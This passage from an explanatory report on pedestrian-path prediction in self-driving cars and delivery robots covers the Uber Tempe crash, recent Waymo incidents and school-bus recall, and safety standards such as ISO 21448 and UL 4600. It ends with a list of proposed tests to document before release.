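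When the system detected the danger, 1.2 seconds before impact, it suppressed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it was worried about false alarms. The system then calculated that it couldn't avoid the collision within its braking limits, so it sounded an alert and planned only a gentle slowdown, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

The constant-velocity baseline, which extends her last few steps in a straight line, would probably have placed her in the car's lane early enough, so this wasn't a subtle failure of social prediction. ADE on a standard benchmark wouldn't have revealed the fault, because the recordings supply an unbroken track and a correct label for every person.

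The NTSB gave the probable cause of the crash as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, not as a prediction error. It listed Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor and found separately that Uber did not adequately manage the risk of the system misclassifying pedestrians and mispredicting their paths. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes. Uber told investigators that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact, according to Fortune (2019). Herzberg was alone, so group avoidance played no part in the crash.

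### Incidents in 2025 and 2026

Recent cases involving Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, are much harder to connect to prediction. In three serious cases from the summer of 2026, another car hit somebody first.

In Dallas in August, a man died after a car struck him and sent him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to the police account in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). In Los Angeles on 26 July, a car struck a pedestrian, crossed into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo, according to Waymo's report, relayed by the online incident registry The Machine Record in *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard*. The pedestrian was seriously injured.

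The July case in Miami Beach involved a cyclist. According to Waymo's account, reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*, the taxi had been yielding to a pedestrian and had stopped for a car pulling out. That car made a U-turn and hit the cyclist, whose bicycle slid into the stationary taxi. Nothing in these accounts is a reason to blame the taxi's pedestrian forecasts, let alone its handling of groups.

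The main official complaint of the period is that Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses with flashing red lights in Atlanta and Austin. The company recalled its software in December 2025. Chen (2026), in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, reported that the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, was examining whether the recall had worked.

The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that the inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said it had fully deployed the fix. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions. The law requires drivers to stop for a school bus whether or not a child is in view, so the known failure is a failure to obey a traffic rule. The paths of children near the bus still matter, but a better pedestrian predictor wouldn't necessarily prevent this failure.

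Public records rarely allow a firmer conclusion. The Miami Beach narrative describes each party's movements and records that the automated system was engaged, but omits the paths the taxi predicted, how the taxi classified the people around it and when it first detected them. The Tempe investigators could identify the prediction failure only because the vehicle's logs contained all of this.

Even less evidence is available for pavement delivery robots. NHTSA's crash-reporting order applies to motor vehicles, so its records would not normally include a robot knocking somebody over. News stories and complaints to city councils can show that people find the robots obstructive, but not whether the cause was a bad forecast, a late detection or a deliberate routing choice.

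### What rules and standards require

Of the main standards, ISO 13482, the safety standard for personal care robots, is the most relevant to delivery robots. Its 2014 edition covers mobile servants, wearable or supporting devices and robots that carry people, so it applies to delivery robots only by analogy. It requires manufacturers to assess hazards and reduce them, for example by limiting speed or stopping before contact. A robot with good sensors and brakes could meet the standard without predicting where people will walk.

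ISO 21448 is more relevant to prediction. It covers hazards that arise when nothing in a road vehicle has broken but the system isn't good enough for the situation, as in the Tempe crash. Developers who follow it look for conditions that trigger these hazards, test them, search for unknown ones and justify the remaining risk. The standard doesn't set a minimum accuracy for forecasts.

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe. The argument must cover prediction, among other functions, but the developer chooses the measures and the pass marks. Leaving that choice to the developer makes sense for a standard that covers many kinds of machine, but it also means a developer could offer a best-of-20 ADE as evidence unless an assessor objected.

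UN Regulation 157, for automated lane keeping, requires the car to avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses in front of it at up to 5 km/h. This tests the car's behaviour, which is what ultimately matters, but with one person on a simple path. The regulation applies to roads where pedestrians are banned. UN negotiators have also drafted a broader regulation for automated driving that relies on safety cases and audits as well as tests.

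Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets the aim that automated vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. This arguably covers groups, since a careful driver would expect a child to follow a parent into the road, but the Act sets no test for it. In the United States, according to a letter from NHTSA (2020), the NTSB responded to the Tempe crash by recommending that NHTSA require a safety self-assessment from anyone testing automated vehicles on public roads, and that it evaluate those assessments. Companies would still choose their own prediction tests under this scheme.

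None of these rules and standards sets a maximum prediction error, and none appears to test how a vehicle or robot behaves around people who are together. A developer can therefore comply with them without measuring group avoidance.

### Tests to document before release

The studies and the Tempe case suggest tests that a developer should document, reporting raw counts as well as averages.

1. Accuracy on tracks from the vehicle's own sensors, in places that were not in the training data. The report should include the constant-velocity baseline, a single prediction per person and the number of distinct people tested.
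2. Missed crossings and false crossings, counted separately. The forecasts should cover at least the time the vehicle needs to stop from its highest permitted speed.
3. Whether the probabilities are right. Of the people given a 5% chance of entering the vehicle's path, about 5% should do so. Checking this near the braking threshold takes a lot of data, because the threshold may be as low as 1%.
4. Short and broken tracks, including people who appear from behind a parked van, people whose classification changes, and people crossing away from a marked crossing. Someone pushing a bicycle belongs in this set.
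5. The full delay from sensor to brakes on the vehicle's own computer, in the busiest scene it may enter. The slowest cases matter more than the average.
6. Behaviour around groups. A delivery robot needs collision and group-intrusion rates for its forecasts and its own route, compared with people's rates in the same encounters. A car needs a test of whether it expects companions to follow each other off the kerb.
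7. Closed-loop runs with the same planner using the new predictor and constant velocity. Some of the pedestrians should make way and some should not, and the runs should be numerous enough to detect a difference that would matter.
8. Repeated runs of the same scenes, with the spread reported, so that a gain of 3 centimetres isn't mistaken for progress when the software varies by 5.
9. Separate results for darkness, rain, children and people using wheelchairs or other mobility aids, with the number of cases for each.
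10. Deliberate failures, in which the test team delays the forecast, removes it or replaces it with a wrong one. The vehicle should still slow down or stop in time, without relying on a person who may be looking at a phone.
11. A check that the logs keep every classification, predicted path and braking decision, with times, so that investigators can reconstruct a crash as they did in Tempe.
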